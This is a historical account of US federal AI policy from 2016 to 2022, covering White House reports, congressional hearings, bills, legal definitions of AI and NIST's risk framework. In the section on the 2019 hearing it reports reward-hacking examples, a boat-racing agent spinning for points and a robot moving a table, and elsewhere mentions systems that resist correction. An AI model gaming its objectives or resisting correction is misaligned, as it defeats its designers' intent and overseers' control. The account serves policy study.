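Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin who had written about superintelligent machines since 2002, thought the council's report underestimated AI's impact. The report said many people had compared AI's promise with the effects of mobile computing. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) thought a better comparison was the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected OSTP's staff knew this and were trying not to alarm people, though he gave no evidence.

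Hibbard worried mainly about inequality. He argued that human brains are all roughly equal in intelligence, but artificial ones could differ as much as buildings do in size. Rich people would buy larger brains, which would make them richer still, until ordinary humans could no longer understand the most important policy debates. He therefore wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and inner workings of every advanced AI system. The council had asked for much less. It mainly wanted agencies to check the transparency of AI that state and local governments buy with federal grants to make decisions about individuals.

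Hibbard admitted that publishing how a powerful system works could help someone build a harmful one. He answered that the government should search for dangerous AI as it already searches for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. That would have been an enormous programme, and few people who expected AI to matter only as much as the smartphone would have funded it. The value of his plan depends heavily on how powerful AI will become, and the council's argument leaves little room for such policies.

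MIRI was much happier with the report, calling it "very promising" and its recommendations on AGI reasonable. MIRI had asked for research rather than regulation, and the council had endorsed research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. Having the White House discuss the subject at all also had some value for MIRI, which many AI researchers still ignored.

### Safety recommendations, the research plan and Obama

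The report's chapter on safety and control closely follows the discussion at the Pittsburgh workshop. The council was mainly concerned with the move from the "closed world" of the laboratory to an open world full of things designers did not anticipate. The council also treated safety and fairness as related technical problems, since both involve preventing unintended behaviour and producing evidence that a system can be trusted. For example, a program that captioned photographs had labelled some dark-skinned people as gorillas, although tests had shown it was accurate on most pictures. More extensive testing of how it labelled faces might have caught the error.

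One of the report's 23 recommendations called for a mature field of AI safety engineering, much as AAAI had proposed. The council addressed it to AI professionals, safety professionals and their societies. The recommendation did not assign a task to any federal agency or propose a specific amount of funding.

The companion document, the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, came from NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal research on computing. The plan's fourth strategy covers safety and security, and lists four reasons why AI systems are hard to make safe. The systems may work in environments too complex to test fully, their behaviour may change as they learn, their programmed goals may not match what people intended, and their users vary in how they respond.

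One paragraph in that strategy, on "long-term AI safety and value-alignment", goes well beyond anything the council recommended. It says that AI systems may eventually rewrite substantial parts of their own software, and it calls for four kinds of research to keep them safe:

- designs in which a system checks whether its behaviour still fits its designers' original goals
- ways to confine a system while people evaluate it
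- methods by which a system can infer what its users value
- values that provably survive when a system modifies itself

This was close to MIRI's research agenda. The plan's footnotes cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and a survey of responses to catastrophic risk from AGI, so whoever drafted it clearly knew the specialists' work. The plan listed research that would make little sense unless somebody took the danger seriously, while another White House document from the same month described the danger as speculative. The two are compatible, since the council had also endorsed long-term research. But the plan's paragraph on this research is only two sentences long and assigns no agency or budget to the work. As with Sherman's clause, nobody had to act on it, although an official could tell from the text what to fund.

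President Obama took much the same view as the council in an interview with *Wired* that autumn. In the passages MIRI quotes, he said general AI was still "a reasonably long way away", and that he had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats. He had talked to people such as Elon Musk who feared superintelligent machines, and he saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show general intelligence approaching. If it came in three or five decades, he thought, the next generations would "see it coming and figure it out".

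Obama's confidence depended on someone in government keeping watch. Donald Trump won the presidential election on 8 November, less than four weeks after the report appeared, and responsibility for monitoring the milestones passed to an administration that had not helped choose them.

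## Congressional hearings and the witnesses they called

Three weeks after the 2016 election, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence". Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired it, and Gary Peters of Michigan was the senior Democrat. *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, published by Cruz's office, called it the first hearing in Congress devoted solely to AI. Over the next three years, members of both parties asked witnesses whether people might lose control of intelligent machines. The witnesses mostly asked Congress for research money, training and better measurement of AI progress.

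### How a hearing shapes the agenda

The chair chooses the subject of a hearing, and committee staff usually recruit the witnesses and brief the members. In the House Science Committee's *Hearing Charter* (2018), majority staff told members that one purpose of a hearing that June was to understand the difference between narrow and general AI, so AGI was on the agenda before any witness spoke.

Witnesses usually get five minutes to speak, but they can submit much longer written statements, and members can send them more questions afterwards. The committee publishes the record, so someone drafting a bill two years later can look up what a witness asked for, even if no member showed interest at the time.

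The White House had done much of the groundwork for the 2016 hearing. The subcommittee oversaw OSTP, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Space, Science, and Competitiveness*. The hearing notice, *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing*, mentioned the 23 recommendations the White House had published in October. Two of the witnesses, Eric Horvitz and Andrew Moore, had taken part in the Pittsburgh workshop. Cruz invited five people, but Route Fifty (2016) reported that four testified.

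| Date | Committee | Chair | Witnesses | On safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2016 | Senate Commerce subcommittee on space, science and competitiveness | Ted Cruz | Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Steve Chien (NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory), Eric Horvitz (Microsoft), Andrew Moore (Carnegie Mellon) | No imminent threat, but time to start thinking about it |
| 18 April 2018 | House Oversight subcommittee on information technology | Will Hurd | Ben Buchanan (Harvard), Jack Clark (OpenAI), Terah Lyons (Partnership on AI), Gary Shapiro (Consumer Technology Association) | Buchanan: a severe risk that researchers had barely begun to study |
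| 26 June 2018 | House Science subcommittees on research and on energy | Barbara Comstock and Randy Weber | Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Fei-Fei Li (AI4ALL), Tim Persons (Government Accountability Office) | Brockman: AGI might pursue badly specified goals |
| 26 June 2019 | House Science | Eddie Bernice Johnson | Joy Buolamwini (Algorithmic Justice League), Jack Clark (OpenAI), Georgia Tourassi (Oak Ridge National Laboratory), Meredith Whittaker (AI Now Institute) | Clark: fund safety research and tools to detect systems that resist correction |

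An OpenAI employee testified at all four hearings. Nobody from MIRI, the Future of Life Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute testified at any of them, although all three had written to OSTP in 2016. Members therefore heard about loss of control mainly from a laboratory that was trying to build AGI. Such a witness knew the technology well but had little reason to propose limits on it.

### "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"

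Cruz opened by citing a forecast by the consultancy Accenture that AI could double annual growth rates by 2035, and he warned that ceding leadership to China or Russia could affect national security. His prepared remarks mentioned privacy, but not accidents or loss of control.

During questions, Cruz brought up Skynet, the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, and asked whether Elon Musk was right to fear that AI researchers were "summoning the demon", according to the Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"*. Musk was then co-chair of OpenAI, where one of the witnesses worked. The panel saw no imminent threat, and Moore called current systems "idiot savants", but the panel agreed that it was time to start thinking about such dangers.

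The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016) quotes Brockman as saying that general AI could be "ten to a hundred years away". That range was too wide to be much help to a senator, since it meant AGI could arrive within two Senate terms or after the lifetimes of everyone at the hearing.

Horvitz and Brockman both cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in their written statements. In *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2016) presented AI largely as a way to prevent accidents. He cited studies estimating that preventable hospital errors killed at least 250,000 Americans a year, and research suggesting that automatic warnings and braking could cut serious injuries from rear-end collisions by nearly half.

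He also explained how AI could cause accidents. Besides the unforeseen situations that had concerned the Pittsburgh workshop, he mentioned attacks on parts of a system and the fear that a system might alter its own machinery. Horvitz described several lines of research on these problems:

- **Verification:** Engineers prove mathematically that a system will stay within certain limits, or monitor it as it runs.
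- **Control theory:** They design a controller that keeps the probability of failure below a chosen level, provided that its assumptions about the world hold.
- **Failsafe design:** They borrow methods from other branches of engineering for making a machine fail harmlessly.
- **Shared control:** They make sure that a person understands what the machine is doing when control passes between them.

Horvitz's testimony ended with recommendations on research funding, public data, ethics, privacy and training. None dealt separately with safety, which he had discussed earlier.

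*Statement of Greg Brockman* contains less about how systems fail and more policy requests. Brockman asked for funding for open basic research, public measurement of AI progress, and early coordination between government and industry on safety, security and ethics.

He cited evidence that the best level of research spending for society was two to four times the actual level. He said industrial laboratories were publishing everything they discovered, which drew scientists to the United States and let Americans shape the field's culture.

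Brockman's main example of measurement was self-driving cars. In 2004 DARPA held a race over a 150-mile desert course, and the best car managed seven miles. In 2007 six of the eleven teams finished a course that imitated city streets. The contests showed how quickly the technology was improving and sped it up by giving researchers a target. Brockman treated both as benefits, though someone worried about loss of control might want the measurement without the acceleration. He also asked the government to monitor the whole field and forecast when significant applications would arrive.

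On coordination, Brockman compared AI with the internet, whose designers had treated security as an afterthought. Companies were still dealing with the consequences in 2016. He asked for the White House's subcommittee on AI to meet companies regularly, so that the companies would know what to monitor on the government's behalf, but he did not ask for safety rules.

Moore concentrated on the shortage of experts. In his written statement, Moore (2016) estimated that a graduate with expert training in AI added $5 million to $10 million to a company's bottom line. He mentioned "provable AI safety" only in a list of advances that had come from universities. In Pittsburgh he had stressed the danger of accidents, but at this hearing he focused on competitiveness, the subcommittee's subject.

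### The Hurd and Kelly hearings

A House subcommittee on information technology, led by Will Hurd, a Texas Republican, and Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat, held three hearings on AI between February and April 2018. The transcript of the last, the House Oversight Committee's *Game Changers* (2018), shows how much outside events could affect the discussion. A week earlier, Facebook's chief executive had appeared before Congress over the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica's misuse of data on as many as 87 million users. At the AI hearing, Kelly spent her whole first round of questions on privacy and data security.

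Ben Buchanan, a Harvard cybersecurity researcher, told the subcommittee that AI safety made people think of *Terminator*. He said the problem was subtler in practice, "though the risk is still quite severe", and that researchers had "barely scratched the surface" of it. No member asked him to elaborate on that remark.

Jack Clark, OpenAI's strategy and communications director, called for a "measurement moonshot" to track where AI was heading. When Hurd asked how he would judge a contest to reduce Medicare overpayments, Clark first warned against picking the wrong goal, then suggested scoring entrants on how quickly people got through the system. He could not think of a very bad outcome, though he advised testing the goal first. But an agency could meet that goal by turning people away faster. Clark knew the problem of badly chosen goals from his work and still came close to an example of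 it when answering live, which probably illustrates the difficulty better than the prepared statements did.

Darrell Issa, a California Republican, asked whether the Commerce Department needed power to control exports of AI, as it did for satellites and nuclear technology. Clark called this a question of "existential importance" but said export controls "do not really apply here". He said AI ran on consumer hardware and relied on high-school mathematics, and he preferred to develop shared norms about acceptable use and safety. Issa later played a recording of HAL, the computer in *2001*, being shut down, and argued that people should be able to question an algorithm about its decisions.

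Clark was right that a government can hardly restrict school mathematics, but it can restrict who buys computing hardware. In June, Brockman told another committee that OpenAI's latest game-playing system had needed a cluster of around 10,000 machines. Few organisations could assemble that much hardware. In October 2022 the Commerce Department limited exports of advanced AI chips to China.

The subcommittee's report, *Rise of the Machines* (Hurd and Kelly, 2018), came out in September. It drew on the published testimony and on meetings with experts that staff from both parties held together outside the hearings. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Chairman Hurd and Ranking Member Kelly Release New Report on Artificial Intelligence*, the report urged the government to consider and prepare for the ways AI could harm people and society.

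HPCwire noted that the report's conclusions applied to narrow AI and not to general AI. The report could therefore cover misuse, because criminals could already use narrow systems, but not the systems most closely associated with loss of control. Hurd thought general AI was distant, saying in OODA Loop's *The Future of AI Policy Is Largely Unwritten* that it would not arrive until people had fully realised the capabilities of quantum computing. Companies have since built far more general systems on conventional chips.

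Hurd and Kelly's subcommittee had no power over research budgets and their report was short, but they continued the work with the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank. The center's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* describes itself as a continuation of that report, meant to give legislators possible actions for a national strategy.

### A dispute about AGI in June 2018

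At the House Science Committee's hearing on 26 June 2018, two witnesses disagreed about when AGI might arrive. Barbara Comstock, a Virginia Republican, began by asking whether people might one day "lose control over machines of our own creation". She called the idea far-fetched but said scientists were discussing it. She added that her constituents cared more about cybersecurity, privacy and jobs.

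Tim Persons, chief scientist at Congress's audit and investigative agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), said general AI was unlikely for decades, if it came at all. Brockman thought it might come sooner than most people expected. An OpenAI study had found that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every three and a half months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. He compared this to extending a phone battery's life from one day to 800 years. If the trend continued for another five years, as OpenAI expected, the battery would last 100 million years.

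Brockman said nobody knew whether the extra computing power, with better algorithms, would be enough to produce AGI in that time, so nobody could confidently rule it out. This was a stronger argument for Congress than his earlier range of ten to a hundred years, because members could accept it without agreeing on a date. It also challenged the White House's 2016 reasoning, which depended on AGI being decades away.

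He then warned that a machine might pursue goals its operator had specified badly, that malicious people might take over a system already in use, and that the economy might grow out of control without improving human lives.

Daniel Lipinski, an Illinois Democrat, asked Persons and Brockman why they disagreed. Persons replied that many experts were "mildly skeptical", partly because nobody had properly defined intelligence, which made it hard to imitate. Bill Foster, another Illinois Democrat, who had used neural networks as a physicist in the 1990s, said the algorithms had changed little since then but the difference in computing power was "breathtaking". He also pointed out that GAO had gathered its experts a year earlier, so their opinions were already a little dated. Later developments have supported Brockman's refusal to rule out rapid progress more than they have supported GAO's forecast.

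Foster wanted to restore funding for Congress's own Office of Technology Assessment, which until the 1990s could advise members quickly on technical questions.

Most other questions concerned jobs, education and competition. Dana Rohrabacher, who in 2003 had shown little patience for research on technology's social effects, now feared that machines would take work from less skilled people. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had co-founded a nonprofit to teach AI to under-represented students, said her "doomsday scenario" was to wake up in 20 years and find that the field still lacked diversity. All three witnesses said yes when Randy Weber, a Texas Republican, asked whether losing dominance in AI would put the country in a bad position.

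OpenAI's position on openness had also begun to change. In 2016 Brockman had told the Senate that the biggest risk was losing the field's openness. Now, answering a question about espionage, he said researchers needed to discuss which things were "too powerful" to share. Publishing everything had looked like an American advantage when the main worry was competition, but concern about misuse made it harder to defend.

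### Safety at an ethics hearing

Democrats controlled the House by June 2019, when the Science Committee, chaired by Eddie Bernice Johnson of Texas, held a hearing on AI's societal and ethical implications. A year earlier, Johnson (2018) had said in *Opening Statement* that the committee should support policies for the "safe, responsible development" of AI. *House Science Committee Hosts Hearing on Societal and Ethical Implications*, from the Consortium of Social Science Associations, reports that members and witnesses discussed bias, work and the economy. Two of the witnesses, Whittaker and Buolamwini, came from groups that studied the harms of AI already in use.

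*Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2019) divided AI failures into those caused by how people develop a system and those caused by its learning algorithm. In an example of the first kind, IBM's Watson had sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments because of poor choices about data and expert advice. In an example of the second kind, an OpenAI system playing a boat-racing game learned to spin in a lagoon, collecting points and setting itself on fire, because its designers had rewarded points instead of finishing the race. Similarly, a simulated robot that was supposed to slide a hockey puck across a table moved the whole table instead.

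Clark said development failures were currently more common and did more harm, while algorithmic failures might matter more in the long term. In his example of both, a company tells a video site's recommendation system to maximise engagement. The system may then learn to promote extremist material, and the company does not study the effects closely enough to notice. The fault is much the same as the boat's, but a member of Congress could recognise this example from the news, and it suited a hearing on ethics.

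He also wrote that he felt free to be blunt because OpenAI sold no commercial products and so had no business that regulation could damage. OpenAI began selling access to its language models the following year.

### The two AI caucuses

Interested members also met in caucuses, groups that can arrange talks and briefings but have no formal power over bills. John Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, launched the House AI Caucus in 2017 with Pete Olson, a Texas Republican. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, founded its Senate counterpart in 2019.

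Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat with a doctorate in mathematics, became a co-chair of the House caucus. In September 2022 a reporter asked him what his colleagues got wrong about AI. "They basically don't understand what it means," he replied, according to Roll Call's *Europe's approach to regulate AI seen as too hasty for US*. The misunderstanding he had in mind was at least partly the fear of losing control of AI. He dismissed the idea of "some big mind that's going to take over the world" and said AI would make people more productive, though it might displace some workers.

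McNerney recalled a "tremendous amount of interest in learning about AI" among members and their staff, but said attendance at caucus meetings fell "pretty significantly" after the COVID-19 pandemic and the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Dragos Tudorache, a member of the European Parliament who contacted McNerney in 2021 while working on the European Union's AI law, thought only a "handful of lawmakers" in Congress were concerned until ChatGPT came out. Both accounts are recollections rather than attendance records, but they suggest that the hearings of 2016 to 2019 had not created a large group of informed members.

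### From a request for measurement to NIST

At all four hearings, OpenAI's witnesses asked the government to measure AI progress, and Clark's request became more specific each time he made it. In April 2018 he asked for a moonshot that would serve as an early warning system, and Buchanan and Shapiro endorsed measurement at the same hearing. In 2019 Clark asked for something like a public weather-forecasting service for AI and suggested that NIST might develop tests for bias. He also said the Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, a bill then before Congress, could help by increasing NIST's funding.

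Congress gave NIST a larger role in the National AI Initiative Act of January 2021, which directed it to develop a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. The hearing records make it plausible, but do not prove, that Brockman's 2016 testimony influenced the law.

The White House had recommended monitoring AI progress before Brockman did, and his statement cited that recommendation with approval. Before he spoke at the June 2018 hearing, Comstock and Lamar Smith, the Texas Republican who chaired the full committee, announced a bill directing NIST to support AI development. When McNerney later asked whether AI needed its own agency, Brockman said existing ones would do and that he was "very encouraged" by talk of a role for NIST. He was welcoming a decision that others had already made. OpenAI might have influenced that decision earlier, in private meetings or through Clark's testimony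 in April, but showing this would require a draft of the bill or an account from someone who wrote it.

The result also differed from OpenAI's request for forecasts of how fast AI capabilities were advancing, which were meant to give policymakers some warning of AGI. A risk framework is guidance for organisations on managing the systems they build or use, and an agency could complete one without estimating when a more dangerous system might arrive.

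## Bills and statutes that carried safety language

On 12 December 2017, a year after the Cruz hearing, members of both chambers introduced the Fundamentally Understanding the Usability and Realistic Evolution of Artificial Intelligence Act (FUTURE of AI Act), which defined artificial general intelligence. Maria Cantwell of Washington and Ed Markey of Massachusetts, both Democrats, sponsored it in the Senate with Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. John Delaney and Pete Olson, who had launched the House AI Caucus that year, introduced the House version. Neither chamber voted on it, but most of its definition of AI became law eight months later as part of a defence bill.

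### The FUTURE of AI Act

The sponsors complained that the United States had no federal policy on AI and that no part of the government was responsible for it, according to Senator Maria Cantwell's *Cantwell, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Bill to Further Understand and Promote Development* (2017). They wanted the Commerce Department to take the lead and to set up an advisory committee, which would report on four concerns:

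- changes to the workforce, including retraining
- the privacy of individuals
- the global competitiveness of American companies
- bias in AI systems

In the same press release, Cantwell and Young talked about economic growth, and Delaney compared AI to the steam engine. Markey was the most worried of the five, but his worries were about jobs and privacy. None of them mentioned accidents or loss of control.

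The Senate text of the *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* would have given the advisory committee nineteen voting members: five researchers, six people from industry, six from civil society and two from organised labour. Officials from at least eight government bodies, including NIST and the Federal Trade Commission, would have been nonvoting members. The bill reserved no seat for the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. Private donors, possibly including companies or foundations with strong views on AI, could have funded up to half of the committee's spending.

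The committee was to advise on both AGI and narrow AI, but its long list of topics included nothing about keeping either under control, and the word "safety" does not appear in the bill. The closest topics were who is responsible when an AI system breaks the law and whether the technology had outpaced consumer protection rules. The bill mentioned harmful outcomes only as part of a study of bias. A member who wanted to discuss loss of control would probably have had to use the clause that allowed the committee to study "such other matters" as it considered appropriate.

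This is odd because the sponsors, or their staff, had clearly read the White House report of October 2016. They used its definitions but not its chapter on safety and control.

### What the sponsors changed

The bill defines AGI in nearly the same words as the White House's National Science and Technology Council had, starting with the phrase "notional future". But it replaces the council's "the full range of cognitive tasks" with "cognitive, emotional, and social behaviors".

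The change made the definition harder to meet. A system that could design computer chips, run a company and write its own successor, but was very bad at comforting a grieving friend, could arguably meet the White House definition but would fail the sponsors'. People worried about loss of control would care far more about the first three abilities than the fourth.

The difference had no practical effect in 2017, because the bill imposed no duties based on the definition and let the advisory committee revise it. If a later law had used the same definition to require companies to report or test AGI systems, a developer could have avoided the requirement by showing that its system had poor social skills.

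The sponsors copied the definition of narrow AI even more closely. They gave the council's four examples in the same order: strategic games, language translation, self-driving vehicles and image recognition.

The council had declined to choose one definition of AI in general, but it had summarised four categories from a popular textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The sponsors turned three of those categories into legislative text and kept most of the examples. They left out the fourth, systems that think rationally, such as logic solvers. They added two parts, one on systems that learn or that work "without significant human oversight", and one on techniques such as machine learning.

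### How the definition outlived the bill

The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's tracking page, *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* (2017), lists no later action. On 20 March 2018 Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, introduced the *National Security Commission Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018*, a bill to create a national commission on AI and security. It contains an edited version of the earlier bill's five-part definition.

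The later version omitted the least precise parts of the earlier bill. These included a sentence suggesting that the more human-like a system is, the more it can be said to use AI, a standard that would be difficult to apply in a budget document. The Turing Test and the definitions of AGI and narrow AI were also removed.

Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, and Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat, used the same five-part definition in the Senate's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018*. Congress then put it, almost word for word, into section 238 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2019, which President Trump signed on 13 August 2018. The American Institute of Physics describes Stefanik as the key lawmaker behind another part of that act, the provision creating the commission. The definition probably reached the defence bill through her bill, but the evidence for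 this is the wording and her committee seat, not a drafter's account.

| Element | White House report, 2016 | FUTURE of AI Act, 2017 | Section 238, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking like a human | Cognitive architectures and neural networks | Same examples | Same examples, merged with the next element |
| Acting like a human | Includes passing the Turing Test | Includes passing the Turing Test | No mention of the test |
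| Thinking rationally | Logic solvers | Omitted | Omitted |
| Acting rationally | Software agents and robots that achieve goals | Same examples | Same examples |
| Learning, or working without much oversight | Not a category | Added | Kept, with "data sets" specified |
| Techniques such as machine learning | Not a category | Added | Kept |
| AGI | As able as a person across cognitive tasks | Adds emotional and social behaviour | No definition |

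Section 238 ordered the Secretary of Defense to plan and coordinate the department's work on AI, according to *New defense policy a reminder that US is not alone* (2018), an article from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The department also had to write guidance on ethical and legal policies for AI. These tasks required it to know which projects counted as AI, but not to define AGI. Section 238 therefore left out the only part of the White House's wording that concerned more dangerous future systems.

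A definition from a failed bill can reappear in later bills because copying a definition is easier than writing one. A legislative aide who has a week to draft an AI bill can take text that lawyers have already edited, and other offices are less likely to object to words they have seen before. Garcia and Tursman, who edited a 2026 handbook of legal definitions of AI for Aspen Digital, heard about this practice from legislative staff. They found the same phrases in laws with very different purposes, and little awareness of the assumptions that came with them.

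The Congressional Research Service also helped circulate the sponsors' wording. In April 2018 it told members that the government had no official definition of AI and quoted the one in the FUTURE of AI Act, although the bill had not moved in four months. By January 2019 it had replaced that passage with the definition in section 238 of the NDAA. Someone reading only the update would not have known that the definition came from a civilian bill about jobs and privacy. Tursman's own timeline in the Aspen handbook lists the NDAA's definition as the first in Congress, although the FUTURE of AI Act had included one in 2017.

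Once a definition is in a statute, drafters can cite its section number instead of copying it. The Advancing American AI Act of December 2022, which deals with federal agencies' own use of AI, defines the term by citing section 238(g). A Senate bill from the following Congress cites both this definition and a newer one Congress adopted in 2020.

Congress probably did not intend its 2018 definition of AI to last this long, since Section 238 also required the Secretary of Defense to produce one within a year. Several federal agencies still incorrectly cite the 2018 version, according to the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Aspen Digital's Defining Technologies of Our Time*, which summarises a chapter by Nathan Walker.

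Dalton, in *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), argues that the breadth of the definition helped the Defense Department coordinate projects and justify spending across many kinds of technology. But he thinks the definition could include basic statistical models and rule-based software, and it does not specify how much human oversight is "significant". An office looking for money could relabel ordinary software as AI.

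Similarly, if Congress had passed a safety law requiring testing for every system that met this definition, the law might have covered a simple program for forecasting demand for spare parts as well as the most capable model in the world. Legislators who wanted to regulate only dangerous systems would have needed a second criterion, such as the computing power used in training or the kind of decision the system made. The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, a bill about automated decisions, took the latter approach and did not define AI.

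### Driverless cars

The AI bills that got furthest in 2017 were about driverless cars. In these bills, "safety" meant product safety, that is, whether a particular vehicle was fit for the road.

The National Science and Technology Council had recommended treating driverless cars as a familiar regulatory problem. If AI changed the risks of a product that an agency already regulated, officials should first ask whether the existing rules were adequate. They should also count the risks AI removed, since driverless cars might prevent many deaths caused by human error. The Transportation Department was building expertise and planned to permit more uses as evidence of safe operation accumulated.

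The House passed the SELF DRIVE Act by voice vote in September 2017. It would have allowed manufacturers to sell many more vehicles that did not meet existing federal standards, some of which assumed a car had a human driver. In return, manufacturers would have had to explain to the government how they were addressing safety. The bill would also have stopped states from setting their own rules for the design and performance of these cars. A Senate committee approved a similar measure, the AV START Act, that October, but the full Senate never voted on it.

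In March 2018, while the Senate bill was pending, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The crash was close to a textbook focusing event, but Congress did not pass a law.

Legislators working on cars had advantages that drafters of a bill on loss of control over AI would have lacked. They could count crashes, and a federal agency already had the power to order recalls. They could also debate a fairly concrete tradeoff, in which the public accepted some risk from new cars in exchange for fewer deaths later. A car that fails a road test can stay off the road until its makers fix it, but no equivalent test existed for the kind of AGI that Brockman described to the House in 2018, and no agency was responsible for developing one.

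### The National AI Initiative Act

On 12 March 2020, Eddie Bernice Johnson, who chaired the House Science Committee, introduced a much larger bill with its senior Republican, Frank Lucas of Oklahoma. The other four sponsors were Jerry McNerney, Pete Olson, Daniel Lipinski and Randy Weber. Lipinski and Weber had already questioned witnesses at the committee's 2018 hearing on AI, and Olson had sponsored the FUTURE of AI Act.

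The House sent Johnson's bill only to her own committee, the Science Committee, because it was mainly about research. Stefanik's commission bill had gone to five committees because it dealt with defence, foreign affairs, education, research and commerce.

The *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020*, as introduced, begins with nine findings. One states that the government "lacks clear understanding" of what AI can do and how it might affect society. Another states that many researchers lacked the data, computers and realistic test sites they needed to design "safe and trustworthy" systems. A third cites the shortage of standards and benchmarks for judging AI before and after its release. These findings resemble the points OpenAI's witnesses had been making to Congress since 2016.

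Congress passed a revised version as Division E of the NDAA for fiscal year 2021. The revision dropped the findings, and some other changes reflected the move into a defense bill. Johnson's version had excluded the Defense Department from its definition of an agency head, but the final version included it. The act also added the purpose of coordinating civilian AI research with the work of the military and intelligence agencies. It no longer listed maximising the benefits of AI "for all American people" as a purpose.

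The United States Code's chapter on the *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020) lists continued American leadership in AI research as its first purpose, and leading the world in developing and using "trustworthy" AI as its second. The chapter doesn't define "trustworthy", and that was probably part of the word's appeal. A civil rights group could take it to mean fair, an army officer reliable under attack, and a researcher worried about loss of control correctable by people.

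The act mentions safety in several places, but usually as one item in a list. For example, agencies must plan their support for research on "ethical, legal, environmental, safety, security, bias, and other appropriate societal issues". The same House committee had handled the nanotechnology act of 2003, and its staff evidently reused that act's wording, adding safety, security and bias.

The new wording had some of the old wording's weakness, because an agency could comply by funding research on bias in hiring software and none on control. Congress went further with the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of basic research. It recognised in the act that some risks may be apparent "as early as the basic research stage", and it required the foundation to report on options for making grant applicants submit a statement on ethics or risk, though not to adopt any of them.

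#### The return of the advisory committee

Cantwell, Young and Markey reintroduced the FUTURE of AI Act on 20 May 2020. In July the Senate Commerce Committee approved it and added the use of AI in law enforcement and security to the list of concerns (*Cantwell Bill Promoting Development and Understanding of Artificial Intelligence Passes Commerce Committee*). BSA, a trade association for software companies, welcomed the vote and argued that the bill would help increase public trust (BSA, 2020). Olson and McNerney introduced a House version that month, and it went to the Science Committee (LegiScan's record of the 2020 bill).

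The revived bill did not become law, but Congress created a very similar committee through the National AI Initiative Act. The Secretary of Commerce appoints its members, as in Cantwell's bill, and several of its duties use her wording. In both texts, the committee's duties cover how AI could improve government operations, "including health care, cybersecurity, infrastructure, and disaster recovery", and responsibility when an AI system violates the law. The committee also has a subcommittee on law enforcement, the subject that senators had just added to the FUTURE of AI Act.

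Unlike Cantwell's 2017 bill, the act requires the committee to consider whether the government is dealing adequately with safety. The committee must also advise the president on the state of AI science, "including progress toward artificial general intelligence". Federal advisers therefore had a continuing duty to report on AGI, which was the closest Congress came in these years to the monitoring that the White House had recommended in 2016.

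This monitoring was weak. The act does not define AGI, because the definition had been dropped from the series of bills two years earlier, and it gives the committee no measurements to work from. After its first report, the committee must report only every three years. At the rate Brockman described to the House in 2018, the computing power used in the largest training runs would grow more than a thousandfold between reports.

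#### A new definition of AI

The act also introduced a second legal definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". In their handbook, Garcia and Tursman trace the definition to a 2019 recommendation by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries.

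The new definition is shorter and easier to apply than the one in section 238, but it fits awkwardly with the central worry about AI safety. Horvitz, Brockman and Clark had all told Congress about systems that did not behave as people wanted, but a reader might assume from the definition that a system's objectives are whatever its designers chose. A court would probably not let a company escape the law on that ground, since designers give every such system some initial objective. The OECD nevertheless revised its own definition in 2024, and some newer definitions refer to "implicit objectives" as well as stated ones.

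### NIST's risk management framework

The act's most influential provision on safety gave the director of NIST two years to develop a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI, working with other public bodies and private organisations. The section of the United States Code that contains the order calls for methods of building trustworthy systems, assessing their trustworthiness, and reducing their risks. NIST also had to produce common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness. Congress listed twelve, with safety third, after explainability and transparency.

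Another part of the section is closer to AI safety as specialists understood it. It mentions research on verification, control, and the ability of systems to withstand "unexpected inputs and adversarial attacks". Horvitz had described some of the same research to the Senate in 2016. But the director "shall" develop the framework and only "may" support this research, so NIST could legally drop the work on control if money was short.

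Congress authorised $64 million for NIST's work under this section in fiscal year 2021, rising to $93.7 million in 2025, for a five-year total of about $391 million. Congress reserved none of it for safety, and all of it still depended on appropriations.

In August 2022 Congress amended the section through the CHIPS and Science Act, a law mainly about semiconductors. The amendment allows, but again does not require, NIST to set up testbeds, including virtual ones, to study the conditions that lead AI systems to fail, malfunction or come under attack. Such a testbed could have examined faults like the one in Clark's boat-racing example.

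NIST asked for public comments in July 2021 and published drafts for further comment in March and August 2022. It released the finished framework on 26 January 2023, a few weeks after the period covered here. In it, NIST advises developers to safely stop building or using a system when catastrophic risks are present, and not to resume until they can manage those risks. This advice was strong by the standards of earlier federal documents. In 2016, the White House had asked for research on long-term risks but had not described when a developer should stop.

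Federal News Network described the framework as non-binding and not specific to any industry. A company could read it, decide that its new model posed no catastrophic risk, and carry on without explaining its reasoning to anyone.

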